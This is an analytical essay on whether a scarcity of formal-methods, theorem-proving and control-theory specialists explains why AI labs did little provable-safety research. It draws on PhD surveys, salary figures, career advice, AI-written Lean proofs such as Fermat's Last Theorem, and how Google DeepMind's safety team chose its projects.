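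Verifiers can handle much larger models when the specification is exact. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a tool for proving that two implementations of the same language model compute the same thing. It took under six minutes for a model with 12 billion parameters, about 87 times as many as the largest network in the competition. Equivalence is easy to state precisely and involves nothing outside the two programs. The proof would reassure an engineer who had rewritten a model to run faster, but it would not show that either version is safe.

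Some of the remaining work on verifying larger networks would suit people the labs already employ. Verifiers run short of memory because the network and the calculated bounds normally have to fit on one graphics chip. Vorobyov and Ilyushin borrowed two methods that engineers use to train large models across several chips. One nearly halved the peak memory per chip on a test network, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but made the bounds much looser on deeper networks. The other left the bounds unchanged and saved 34 to 39 per cent of memory on wide networks. A lab could assign its own training engineers to this work, with a verification researcher to guide them.

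### The dispute over what holds the agenda back

Critics of provable safety argue that these technical gaps are the obstacle, not a lack of staff. They say mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody can describe the physical world completely enough in symbols to prove much about it. One of their examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause it to fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

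The critics also point out that no developer of self-driving cars sells a car with a proof that it will never crash, even though such a proof would be worth a great deal of money and developers already use formal methods on parts of their systems. If the only thing missing were specialists, a rich company might have hired enough of them by now. This evidence is suggestive at most, because car companies and AI labs recruit from the same pool, so a shortage could have held back both.

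Proponents reply that engineers should design systems to be verifiable, rather than try to verify whatever a lab has already trained. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* would let an AI system remain a black box as long as a verifier approves its outputs before they take effect. Proponents also suggest replacing the network with ordinary software, which an AI system could write and people could then verify. Engineers can also specify the safety of a whole system when they can't specify each part. For example, nobody has a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like, but engineers can specify that a car must keep a certain distance from people.

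The paper responds to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. It adds that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the AI system's model might be accurate but in a form that people could neither read nor check.

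The two sides often discuss different projects, even when they use the same example. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It also proposes an AI system that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Critics focus on the broader aim, which would require predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does in a human body. They note that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

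The narrower aim needs no such prediction. A biosafety board could list the sequences that a machine is allowed to make, and engineers could prove that the machine makes nothing else. If the software that checked the list took 2,000 lines, the proof would take about six person-years at seL4's rate, plus work to protect the hardware from tampering. The specification for a project like this is clear enough that a shortage of proof engineers could be what stops it.

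A chatbot that gives advice on any subject fits the critics' case better. If a lab hired 29 proof engineers to work on one, they would have no agreed statement to prove. They could still work on specifications and better verifiers, so the technical obstacle is not entirely separate from staffing. The 2026 competition included only thirteen tools, most from universities. More researchers might have raised the size limit, but they could not have settled what counts as harm by proving theorems.

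## How scarce the skills were

A skill can be scarce because few people have it, because many have it but employers have even more jobs to fill, or because few of the people who have it also know machine learning and want to work on AI safety. A lab can't quickly enlarge a small profession, because training takes years. If the problem is competition for staff, it can outbid other employers. If only the combination of skills and interest is rare, it can teach specialists what they lack or put people with different backgrounds on one team.

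### New PhDs by specialty

The Taulbee Survey is the main annual count of new specialists in computing. In it, the Computing Research Association asks North American departments of computer science, computer engineering and information how many PhDs they awarded and in which specialties. For the *2020 Taulbee Survey* (2021), 179 of 279 departments replied. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) used the survey to break down that year's new computer-science PhDs in the United States. *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) has the latest full set of counts, for degrees awarded between July 2023 and June 2024.

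| Specialty | Share in 2020, US computer science | PhDs in 2023–24, all departments | Share in 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 21.0% | 545 | 30.2% |
| Security | 7.1% | 114 | 6.3% |
| Theory and algorithms | 7.0% | 107 | 5.9% |
| Robotics and vision | 6.3% | 107 | 5.9% |
| Software engineering | 7.3% | 62 | 3.4% |
| Programming languages and compilers | 3.4% | 59 | 3.3% |
| Hardware and architecture | 2.4% | 44 | 2.4% |

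Both columns of shares leave out graduates whose specialty the departments did not report. There were 545 such graduates in 2023–24, as many as specialized in AI. Stanford HAI later gave the AI share for 2020 as 14.9 per cent, and including the unknowns in the total would explain why that figure is lower than the table's. For the year before, CRA (2020) put AI at nearly 17 per cent of all doctorates, with about one in five of unknown specialty, so AI made up about 21 per cent of those with a known specialty.

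New AI PhDs outnumbered those in programming languages, the category closest to formal methods, by about six to one in 2020 and about nine to one by 2024. The share for programming languages fell by two percentage points between 2010 and 2020, then held steady while AI grew.

None of the survey's categories matches the three skills. Someone who proves a compiler correct would probably count under programming languages, but someone who verifies a chip design might count under hardware, and someone who verifies a cryptographic protocol might count under security. The programming-languages category also includes people who design languages or make compilers produce faster code, and they may never have used a proof assistant. Most theorists work on algorithms and, like Scott Aaronson, seldom verify software.

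The count is also incomplete, because only half of the departments replied in 2024. If the other half awarded programming-languages PhDs at the same rate, and graduates whose specialty is unknown had the same mix of specialties as the rest, the total would be about 150 instead of 59. That is probably too high, because the other half includes 35 of the 38 computer engineering departments. Perhaps a third of these graduates did serious verification work, which would mean North America produced roughly 20 to 50 new verification PhDs a year.

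Formal methods was therefore a small profession. A project with 29 proof engineers, the number that seL4's record suggests for 50,000 lines of code, would have needed roughly a whole year's graduates. A lab that wanted three or four people for a pilot project would have needed only a small fraction of a year's graduates, and could also have approached earlier graduates.

Labs could not have increased the supply of formal-methods experts much during the period by creating demand for them. CRA compares the number of new PhD students with the number of graduates five years later, and on that timescale a student who took up verification in 2020 because of a lab's advert would have finished in about 2025. Among the 63 departments and schools that CRA tracked from 2020 to 2025, computer-science doctorates rose by half, from 897 to 1,351 a year, and AI remained the most popular area. New enrolments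 peaked at 1,714 in 2021 and fell to 1,446 by 2025, so the growth may not last.

### Specialists the survey misses

The survey covers North America, but many verification experts work elsewhere. Researchers developed Isabelle in Cambridge and Munich, Rocq in France, and the seL4 proof in Australia. All three labs hired internationally, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so they could recruit from a considerably larger pool than the survey suggests.

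PhD counts also miss people who learned to use a proof assistant in other ways. Many Lean users are mathematicians, who contribute to a shared library of formalised mathematics and do not appear in computing surveys. Others are self-taught. One of them, who wrote a 2021 career guide on formal verification, had worked through two volumes of a standard textbook and written small mathematical libraries in Rocq before finishing a two-year college degree.

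The size of the Lean community is a poor guide to the number of proof engineers, because someone can install Lean to try a puzzle, or formalise a lemma about prime numbers, without learning how to specify an operating system or repair a long proof after the code changes. Professional proof engineers were probably the scarcest of the specialists a provable-safety project needs, but many more people could have learned the work with a year of practice and an experienced colleague to check it.

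### Control theory

People trained in control theory were not scarce in absolute numbers. Electrical, mechanical, aerospace and chemical engineers commonly study it, and their employers use it in autopilots, car stability systems and refineries. The field has had its own international federation since the 1950s. The Taulbee Survey counts few control theorists, because most take their doctorates in engineering departments it does not cover. Membership of control-engineering societies would be a better measure, although many practising engineers never join one and many members are students.

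There is little sign that control engineers were scarce relative to jobs either. Car makers, aircraft makers and robotics companies compete for them, but the discipline trains people for those industries, and a lab would have needed only a few.

The combination with machine learning was rarer, though the distance between the two fields is short. Reinforcement learning and optimal control share a central equation. Let V(s) be the best total reward obtainable from state s. Then

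V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A control theorist usually knows how a leads to s′ and solves the equation directly. A reinforcement-learning researcher usually does not know, and estimates V by trial and error. Someone who can do the first has already learned much of the mathematics of the second. The bibliography of Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, includes work that joins the fields, such as methods for learning a controller and proving that it reaches its goal without entering a forbidden region.

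Interest in AI safety was probably the harder condition to meet. For a control engineer, a safe system is one that stays within its limits. The labs' safety teams were concerned with models that deceive their users or help someone build a weapon, and nothing in a standard control course would lead an engineer to those problems.

None of the three labs' fifteen safety job adverts mentioned control theory or formal methods. A worldwide shortage of control theorists cannot explain why control theory was missing. The labs may have thought it useless for language models, and they could have thought the same of formal methods.

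### ARIA's figure for AI conference papers

In 2023, Dalrymple of ARIA, the British research funding agency, reported that fewer than 0.4 per cent of papers at top AI conferences mention keywords related to mathematical proof or similar formal methods. This figure is frequently cited as a sign of neglect. Dalrymple, who was also lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, contrasted it with benchmarks, by far the most common way of assessing AI systems.

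The figure measures how much attention AI researchers paid to proof, not how many people could do it. At a conference with 3,000 papers, 0.4 per cent would be 12. If the conference grew to 9,000 papers and the same 12 groups kept submitting, the share would fall to 0.13 per cent, although no verification researcher had left the field. Most verification researchers also publish at conferences of their own, so a hundred of them could have been looking for work in AI safety without affecting the figure.

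The keyword method adds some uncertainty because Dalrymple gives neither the keywords nor the conferences. Many machine-learning papers contain a theorem and its proof, so a share this low suggests a fairly narrow list of keywords. A different list could produce a much larger share.

He was writing to define an area for ARIA to fund, and the agency looks for subjects that have received little attention relative to their potential. The figure is good evidence that this subject was neglected. He also wrote that much of the recent work joining AI and formal methods had become feasible only that year, because of the latest language models. If so, some of the neglect before 2023 reflects the limits of the tools, and researchers with the right training had good reason to work on something else.

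### Rival employers and pay

AI labs competed with other companies for verification experts. Chip makers took up formal verification in earnest after a faulty division circuit forced Intel to replace Pentium processors in the 1990s. Amazon employs specialists in automated reasoning to check parts of its cloud service. Trading firms such as Jane Street and start-ups such as Axiom, which builds AI systems for mathematics, later competed for these experts too.

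Demand for formal methods had been weak for much of the field's history. In 1995 Tony Hoare, one of its pioneers, conceded that the world did not suffer much from the kind of problem that formal methods were meant to solve. Software had grown very large and very critical, but he blamed most failures on badly analysed requirements or poor management. Weak demand would keep the profession small, so its size does not by itself show that experts were hard to hire.

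Siek and Batten give the employment status of 55 of the 59 new PhDs in programming languages. Companies hired 27 of the 55, or about half, compared with 62 per cent of the AI graduates. Another 25 stayed in universities, two joined government and one was unemployed.

| First job of 2023–24 PhDs | Programming languages | AI and machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Employment known | 55 | 497 |
| In industry | 27 (49%) | 308 (62%) |
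| In universities | 25 (45%) | 160 (32%) |
| Research share of industry jobs of known type | 12 of 25 (48%) | 229 of 293 (78%) |

If research employers had been competing hard for these graduates, more of them would probably have had research jobs. About half of those who went into industry took non-research jobs, and another 15 graduates took postdoctoral or research posts in university departments, many of which are temporary. A well-paid research post at a lab might have attracted some of them. However, the numbers are small and cover only one year, and some of the 13 in non-research jobs may have been happy with work such as writing compilers.

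Employers who can't fill a post often raise the salary, so a shortage of formal-methods experts would probably also show up in pay. The few figures available show no clear premium for proof skills. The OpenAI Foundation offered $300,000 to $370,000 for a formal-methods director, close to the $315,000 to $340,000 that Anthropic offered for alignment research in January 2026. Anthropic's Security Labs post paid considerably more, but it already did before the advert mentioned formal methods, so the higher pay seems to have been for security experience.

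Fast-growing AI companies also often give employees shares, which can be worth more than their salaries. Shares would have helped a lab recruit from universities and probably from most chip makers, but less from trading firms. OpenAI and Anthropic could afford a handful of proof engineers at whatever the going rate was. A shortage relative to jobs could have made a large team expensive, but it is a weak explanation for having no team.

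Competition may have been stiffer by 2026 for the smaller group of people who knew both Lean and machine learning. Proof start-ups and Google DeepMind's verified-code group wanted to hire the same people. If competition was stiffer, the labs' safety teams would have been competing partly with other teams in their own companies.

### Specialists who also knew machine learning

A provable-safety researcher at a lab would ideally have known verification and machine learning, and cared about the risks of advanced AI. Each condition cuts the number of candidates. Write

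N = F × T × v × m × s,

where F is the number of programming-languages PhDs a year, T the number of years' graduates still working, v the share who did serious verification, m the share of those who also know machine learning and s the share of those who would move into AI safety. With F = 60, T = 20 and v = 1/3, there are 400 verification specialists. If one in ten knows machine learning (m = 1/10) and one in five of those would move (s = 1/5), only eight are left.

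Apart from the starting figure of 60, these values are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the rest of the world and everyone without a PhD. The result depends heavily on whether the employer requires machine learning skills. Without m, there would be 80 candidates instead of eight, and recruiting a team of 29 would be difficult rather than impossible.

Some of the work does not require one person to know both formal methods and machine learning. A proof engineer could verify the ordinary software around a model without knowing how to train one, and could work with a colleague who did. Verifying the network itself does require both kinds of knowledge.

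People with both skills certainly existed. If each of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers had four developers, about 50 people took part, and others with the skills did not compete. But few of the people able to do provable-safety work had AI safety jobs. Even on a generous reading of the outside count from September 2025, only about 4.5 per cent of the field's technical researchers worked in provable safety and related areas.

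That count covers jobs, so it does not measure how many people would have taken one. It leaves out anyone who had all the right skills but found no opening in AI safety and went to verify chips instead. The combination of skills was scarce among people already working in the field, but the evidence does not show how scarce it would have been if a lab had advertised for it.

### What career advisers told verification specialists

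At first, career advice mildly encouraged people to learn formal verification. In June 2020 Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, listed expertise in the subject among promising ideas outside its main recommendations. She thought better proof assistants could be very valuable, perhaps for building AI systems with provable properties as well as for computer security. She said readers could study formal verification at university, or teach themselves if they had a background in computer science, but added that 80,000 Hours had not looked into it much.

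The 2021 career guide by the self-taught Rocq user was more pessimistic, even though the author enjoyed the work and wanted to help others who did. It gave a probability of between two-thirds and three-quarters that an expert in verification tools could not do much to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. The main reason was uncertainty about whether researchers could specify what a safe AI system does. They might write a precise specification and find a way to check it by computer, write one that was too laborious to check, or never manage to write one. A proof assistant would be of great use only in the first case.

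According to the guide, software companies were also unlikely to adopt verified methods just because someone had published them. If regulators one day required proofs, pay and prestige would attract enough specialists without any appeal to altruism. This implies that the supply of proof engineers would follow demand, though with a delay of several years if they had to train first.

One reader, who had worked on machine learning for formal verification before moving to alignment, thought that most people in the effective altruism movement who would be good at verification would be nearly as good at alignment research and would do more good there. That might change if many more people took up theoretical alignment research, but the reader did not think the field had reached that point.

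People with training in proofs, some knowledge of machine learning and a strong interest in AI risk were the rarest candidates, and exactly the ones a provable-safety project would have wanted. Anyone in this group who followed that advice made it smaller still by working on something else. It is impossible to say how many did. They would have applied to the labs for ordinary alignment jobs, which were advertised for people with experimental skills and did not require training in proofs.

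## What could replace the missing specialists

A lab that couldn't find candidates who knew both proofs and machine learning could have trained people in both. From 2025, it could also have used AI systems to write proofs, at first with an expert watching closely.

### Retraining

Labs could have retrained people at any point in the period, but there is little evidence on how long it would have taken. A 2024 estimate was that capable experimenters from other fields may need six months or more to move into AI safety. Verification experts moving into machine learning might have needed longer, because they might also have had to learn how to plan and run experiments, but nobody seems to have measured how long that move takes.

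Learning to use a proof assistant was hard even for people close to the field. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a blog post for the formal-methods company Galois, a practitioner describes teaching himself Lean in 2025, some 15 years after he had worked on the logic of computer programs. He felt "stupid and frustrated", far more than with any other tool he had used. He blamed this partly on confusing software and thin documentation, which he thought were improving, and partly on the work itself, which demands abstract thinking and a tolerance for pedantry that he believed most people lack. He called the people who do it well "vanishingly rare" and very expensive. This is one person's impression in a jokey post, but few if any people in the field have stated the scarcity explanation more directly.

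Formalising proofs by hand is slow for experts too. The mathematician Floris van Doorn told Spektrum in *Beweisprüfer und KI* that a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks, even when all the concepts it needs are already in the computer.

Experts can make the work easier for others by dividing it up. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project to prove the prime number theorem in the proof assistant Lean. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich had drawn up a "blueprint" showing every statement in the proof and which other statements it depends on. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could then each take one statement and prove it. A lab could have copied this arrangement, with one or two experienced proof engineers planning the work and a larger group of ordinary engineers doing most of it. The volunteers had chosen to do this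 work, though, and a lab's engineers might have been less keen.

A lab that wanted the research could have accepted the time needed to train people for it. If each of the 29 people in the earlier estimate, based on seL4, needed a full year of training, that would add 29 person-years to a project of 144, or about a fifth, and delay it by a year. A lab that began in 2021 could have had a trained team by 2022 or 2023, though it would still have needed a few experts to teach the others and check their work.

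### An early trial with Claude Code

Until 2025, AI systems did little to help non-experts formalise a paper. The Galois author wrote that in 2024 such a person could go to graduate school, hope to interest one of the few experts, or give up. He tried specialised theorem-proving models, but none helped much because they were built to prove single theorems. Most of his trouble came from choosing definitions, splitting large claims into smaller ones, and reworking everything when an early choice turned out badly.

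He then tried Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on a 2009 paper he had co-written about programs that run several tasks at once. The agent wrote a plan, and he directed it through the stages, writing almost no Lean himself. It first stated each theorem with a placeholder for the proof, then filled in the proof separately, using Lean's error messages to revise it until it passed Lean's checks. By the time he wrote the post, about half the plan was complete, in 2,535 lines of Lean.

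He thought the job had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. The agent occasionally finished a large task at the first attempt, but more often it needed several rounds of correction, and fairly often it got stuck and kept trying variations of the same idea. In its rarest and most serious mistakes, it got a concept wrong in a way that caused no error in Lean, wrote the mistake into its comments, and later relied on those comments. He considered his experience with theorem proving "absolutely necessary" for finding and undoing these mistakes.

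More than half of the finished code was definitions. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from them, but a person has to judge whether they capture the paper's meaning. So in 2025, Claude Code could save an expert much of the typing, but a team without an expert could not have relied on the result.

### Verified programs in the CLEVER benchmark

A year later agents could verify short programs with much less help. The evidence comes from a benchmark of 161 programming problems that *CLEVER* introduced in 2025. For each problem, an AI system reads an English description and writes a specification in Lean. It then sees the benchmark's reference specification for the first time and must prove that the two are equivalent. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification. In the original tests, with a ten-minute limit, the best methods completed all these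 steps for one problem.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the same problems to three coding agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best agent completed 59 under the original rules. The agents also had better tools than the earlier systems, so the models alone don't account for the improvement.

Many of the remaining failures came from flaws in the benchmark. The researchers judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be wrong, and the benchmark's authors reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Four problems were impossible because of faults in their fixed parts, and two of those would have required settling open questions in mathematics. In another 13 problems, the English description allowed more than one sensible reading, and the agents chose a different one from the reference.

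When the researchers set aside the four impossible problems and let each agent prove its program against its own specification, Claude succeeded on 151 of 157, or 96.2 per cent. GPT-5.4 reached 90.4 per cent and Kimi 75.2 per cent. These scores are less certain than the earlier figure of 59, because each agent judged whether its specification was a fair reading of the English. The researchers inspected Claude's output and found its reasoning reliable.

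In 21 cases the reference specification misinterpreted the English description. Most of the flawed references, 48 of the 80, contained slips in how the authors had expressed the idea in Lean, and the commonest of these slips shows how easily a formula can go wrong. Take a program that finds the largest number in a list. It has no right answer for an empty list, so the specification should have the form

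list is not empty → result is the largest number.

In 15 problems, the benchmark's authors had instead written something of the form

list is not empty ∧ result is the largest number.

The arrow means "if … then" and the wedge means "and". The second version requires the list to be non-empty. No program can guarantee that about its input, so every program fails this version, and an agent is not at fault for failing to find a proof.

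A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because an incorrect program can satisfy it. The three agents proved programs correct against flawed references in 34, 33 and 24 cases. All of these proofs passed Lean's checks, but none showed that the program did what the English description required. A safety team that checked only whether the proof passed would have missed the problem.

The agents were good at finding such errors when they compared two specifications. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose judgments did not count towards the final verdicts, together identified the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 problems with a faulty specification or supporting definition. AI systems can therefore take over some of the checking as well as the proving. The agents were less able to identify which reading an author intended. When the researchers asked Claude for all the admissible readings of 105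 problems, it wrote 290 specifications, and only 15 matched the reference.

Each problem involves a single short function. Sosso and colleagues call for tests on programs with many functions or whole code repositories, which are closer to what a lab would need to verify.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Stacks Project

The evidence that AI agents could manage very large proofs came from mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the task was to rewrite known mathematics in enough detail for the proof assistant Lean to check it. Dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and using about six billion output tokens.

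Tianyi Peng, who ran the project, gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. But he and his colleagues at Columbia University had built the system that made the project possible. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which others, so that each agent can see what to prove next. The platform serves roughly the same purpose as the weekend volunteers' blueprint.

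Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had £1 million and five years to formalise a large part of the theorem himself, did the outside check. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, reports that he compiled the code and ran a program called comparator on it, and "it checks out". His own computer had run out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. Anthropic says a comparator also confirmed that the theorem in its code matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

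The agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, or about 1.2 million lines a day, which is roughly the length of the whole proof in the earlier estimate based on seL4. The comparison is loose because AI-written proofs may be much longer than human ones, and the agents had a published argument to follow. But it suggests that the length of a proof alone was no longer a reason to employ dozens of people.

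Axiom Math, one of the start-ups competing for Lean experts, then released a still larger formalisation on 4 November 2026. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* covers a reference work on algebraic geometry of roughly 7,500 pages and runs to some 16 million lines. Many agents worked in parallel to translate and prove thousands of theorems. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company at first relied on one of its own Lean experts to teach the agents good taste.

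Axiom Math credits 45 people with the project, 11 of them as mathematical contributors. It divides the library into code that a person has compared with the original text and code not yet reviewed this way. Lean has checked the proofs in both parts, so reviewers only need to check whether the definitions and theorems match those in the book. Axiom has invited outsiders to help, but nobody outside the company appears to have published a check of the whole library.

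The largest proof so far followed that month. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Unlike Fermat's theorem, no person had proved it before. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he presented the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and reported "full confidence" the next day.

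### What a passed check leaves open

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to check because it fits on one line, but it can still be written incorrectly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version that looks right, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempt to prove the statement, but it still accepts it as well-formed.

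Longer statements are much harder to check. In October 2026 Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard found that the meaning of the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them not yet in Mathlib. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most unusual cases. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. That is reasonable evidence in mathematics, where experts already know what the answer should be, but a safety specification for a new AI system would have no such known answer.

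A formal proof can also cover less than its readers assume. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code that autumn, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, made a more serious complaint. He argued that OpenAI had announced a proof of the existence part of a famous physics problem but had proved a weaker kind of existence, which the problem's official description explicitly excludes. If a lab announces a proof that its model is safe, outsiders will have to compare the theorem with the announcement in the same way.

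The proof checker may itself have faults. Lean had a bug in 2026 that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs. Programmers have written versions of the checker in several languages. Running a proof through more than one of them reduces this risk, and doing so requires computing power more than specialists.

### Why Jane Street changed its mind

Jane Street could have afforded proof experts, but for 25 years it thought formal methods were worthwhile only in special cases such as hardware design. It changed its mind when programmers began to rely on AI agents.

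Part of the reason was that agents had reduced the work of writing proofs. They do much of the tedious work and can explain the technical details of a proof system, so more of the firm's programmers can use one. Agents also write code faster than people can review it, and that code tends to be complicated and full of odd bugs. A proof could replace some of the review. It could also give an agent better feedback than a test. The firm had seen this with OxCaml, its own version of the OCaml programming language, which can rule out some kinds of bug before a program runs.

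Jane Street began building a formal-methods team and advertised for people in London and New York. In its experience, models still need human guidance through a complex proof. A programmer often knows why a system works but not how to express the reason in a form that a proof assistant will accept. Now that proofs take less work, the firm finds it worthwhile to hire experts it had not wanted before. If other companies reason the same way, AI could make verification specialists harder to hire even as each gets more done.

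### The work that still needs people

Writing proofs is only part of a verification project. Let s be the share of the labour that goes into everything else, mainly choosing the specification, checking that it says what people meant, and modelling the surroundings. If AI makes proof writing k times cheaper, the labour that remains is

s + (1 − s)/k.

If a project needs 29 people, 20 per cent of the work is not sped up (s) and the rest goes 100 times faster (k), the project still needs about 21 per cent of the labour, or six people. If s is 90 per cent and k is unchanged, it needs 26 people. Both values of s are made up, but 20 per cent might suit the DNA synthesiser with its approved list, and 90 per cent might suit a general chatbot.

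Metz reported in the New York Times that labs and start-ups hoped to use Lean to remove bugs from the world's software. Software is harder to specify than mathematics, because mathematicians have long agreed on the rules of their subject, while someone has to decide how each application should behave before an AI system can prove anything about it. Even then, designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it.

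One experiment suggests that agents can do some of this work too. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), agents studied three real codebases, wrote their own specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human labour. They also found bugs in a drone's flight software. A safety team could use such agents on the ordinary code around a model. But agents that take their specifications from existing code can learn its purpose only from the code and its documentation. If the programmers never considered that a drone might fly into a crowd, the agents may not consider it either, and the number of theorems would not reveal the omission.

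Someone who understands the consequences of a failure still has to choose the specification, and someone who reads Lean has to confirm that the formula matches it. Checking the formula takes less training than writing a long proof. Buzzard says a mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell whether a short statement is right. A lab that would once have needed dozens of proof engineers might instead need a few such readers, along with biologists, security experts or others who know the setting.

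Better proof-writing helps even less with the world model. An AI system could have written the proof for the hospital cart in seconds, and Lean would have accepted it, but only measuring the floor would have revealed the slope that the control theorist left out of the model. Engineers will still have to test any such model against the real world, even if an AI system built it.

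## Did the shortage decide which agendas were staffed?

As an argument, the scarcity explanation has four premises:

1. Provable-safety research needs specialists in formal methods, theorem proving or control theory.
2. Too few of these specialists were available.
3. Nothing could replace them.
4. The labs would have staffed the research if the specialists had been available.

The conclusion that the shortage kept the labs from staffing this research follows only if all four premises hold. The first three could be true of a lab that never wanted the research, and in that case the shortage would not have affected what the lab did.

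### Need, supply and substitutes

How many specialists the research needs depends on the project. Guaranteeing that a DNA synthesiser makes only the sequences on an approved list mostly requires proof engineers. A guarantee covering powerful AI in general would require far more people, mostly from other fields. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple described a formal model of all scientific knowledge relevant to human infrastructure. He thought that many thousands of scientists, perhaps hundreds of thousands, would have to audit it with help from AI.

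There were too few specialists for a team of 29 proof engineers, but enough for a pilot project with three or four. Labs often start small, and OpenAI's whole alignment team had seven members in 2020. If a shortage had been the only obstacle, the safety teams would probably have run a few small verification projects and no large ones. But Google DeepMind's AGI safety team listed no verification of AI systems, on any scale, in its 2026 summary of two years' work.

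The claim that nothing could replace the specialists was largely false by 2026, when AI agents were writing very long proofs. It was doubtful before then, because a lab could have retrained engineers over a year or two with a few experts to teach them. Even if these substitutes were slow and expensive, a frontier lab could have afforded them. At $340,000 each, the top of the range that Anthropic advertised for alignment research in January 2026, 29 people would cost about $49 million in salaries over five years. Delay and expense would have changed the decision only at a lab that was already close to starting the research, so the scarcity explanation would still depend on what the labs wanted.

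### How Google DeepMind's team chose its projects

The best support for the fourth premise comes from Rohin Shah, who described in February 2025 how his team at Google DeepMind decided what to work on. The team had enough computing power for all its projects but too few people. Members mostly chose their own projects, as long as they could convince Shah and find collaborators. He said there was no clean answer to how the team set priorities, because they depended on its members' expertise, skills and views. He guessed that his own views accounted for roughly half of the result, but said this number was completely made up.

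Such a team hires people to suit its agenda, but the agenda depends just as much on who is already there. If nobody on the team knows formal verification, nobody is likely to propose it. An outsider couldn't tell from the team's output whether its members had rejected verification or never considered it.

The need for collaborators makes this worse. Take a team of 40 that includes three proof specialists, and suppose a project needs two colleagues besides the person who proposes it. Suppose also that each colleague with the right skills has a one-in-ten chance of joining. An experimenter can ask 36 others, and the chance that at least two join is

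1 − 0.9³⁶ − 36 × 0.1 × 0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.89.

If a proof specialist needs two colleagues to join a project, and each has a one-in-ten chance of agreeing, the team's size matters a great deal. With only two people to ask, the chance that both agree is one in a hundred. With ten specialists on the team, the chance that at least two colleagues agree would be about 23 per cent, and with twenty about 58 per cent. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but it illustrates why hiring one or two proof specialists might have changed very little, since they could easily have ended up helping with other people's experiments.

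Recruitment can then preserve a team's mix of skills, because a team whose projects are all experiments looks for more experimenters, who propose more experiments. About ten members of Shah's team also did substantial mentoring of outside researchers, who learned the team's methods before some of them joined a lab. A team that could find no proof specialists in its early years might therefore have had no proof projects in 2025, even if specialists had become easy to hire by then.

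Shah's account explains how a gap can last, but not how it began. If a team's founders picked experimenters because they thought experiments were more useful, the team would look the same years later as one whose founders couldn't find formal-methods experts.

Shah also described preferences that would have counted against many proof projects even on a team full of specialists. He preferred "roofshots" to research breakthroughs, or "moonshots". A roofshot is fairly simple or obvious work that someone has to see is needed and then do well. He expected a steady series of them to achieve more than a moonshot, and sooner. He counted the team's work on debate as a series of roofshots, so his preference didn't rule out theory. Verifying the ordinary software around a model might also have qualified, but almost anyone would have considered a mathematical guarantee about how a frontier model behaves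 to be a moonshot.

Shah also thought the team should concentrate on what it could do better than outsiders. That meant research that Google DeepMind would eventually want to build into its own practice, or that needed a lab's computing power, best models or confidential knowledge. For other important work, he was more likely to recommend collaborating with outsiders or mentoring them. Much provable-safety research could be done at a university with a proof assistant, so a specialist who proposed it might have been told that it was better suited to someone outside the lab. Shah used to think the team should work on whatever seemed most important, and a proof project might have had a better chance of approval then.

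A team can also be short of people without being short of proof specialists in particular. Shah listed six things he hoped the team would achieve by the end of 2025, such as showing that debate could beat strong alternatives on a realistic task, and he guessed it would manage four or five. An extra recruit could have worked on whatever was falling behind. He also warned that if the team grew by more than about 25 per cent in a short time, which is ten people for a team of 40, each further recruit might do more harm than good. By that estimate, the team could not have absorbed 29 proof engineers at once, even if enough had applied, although the company could have set up a separate team.

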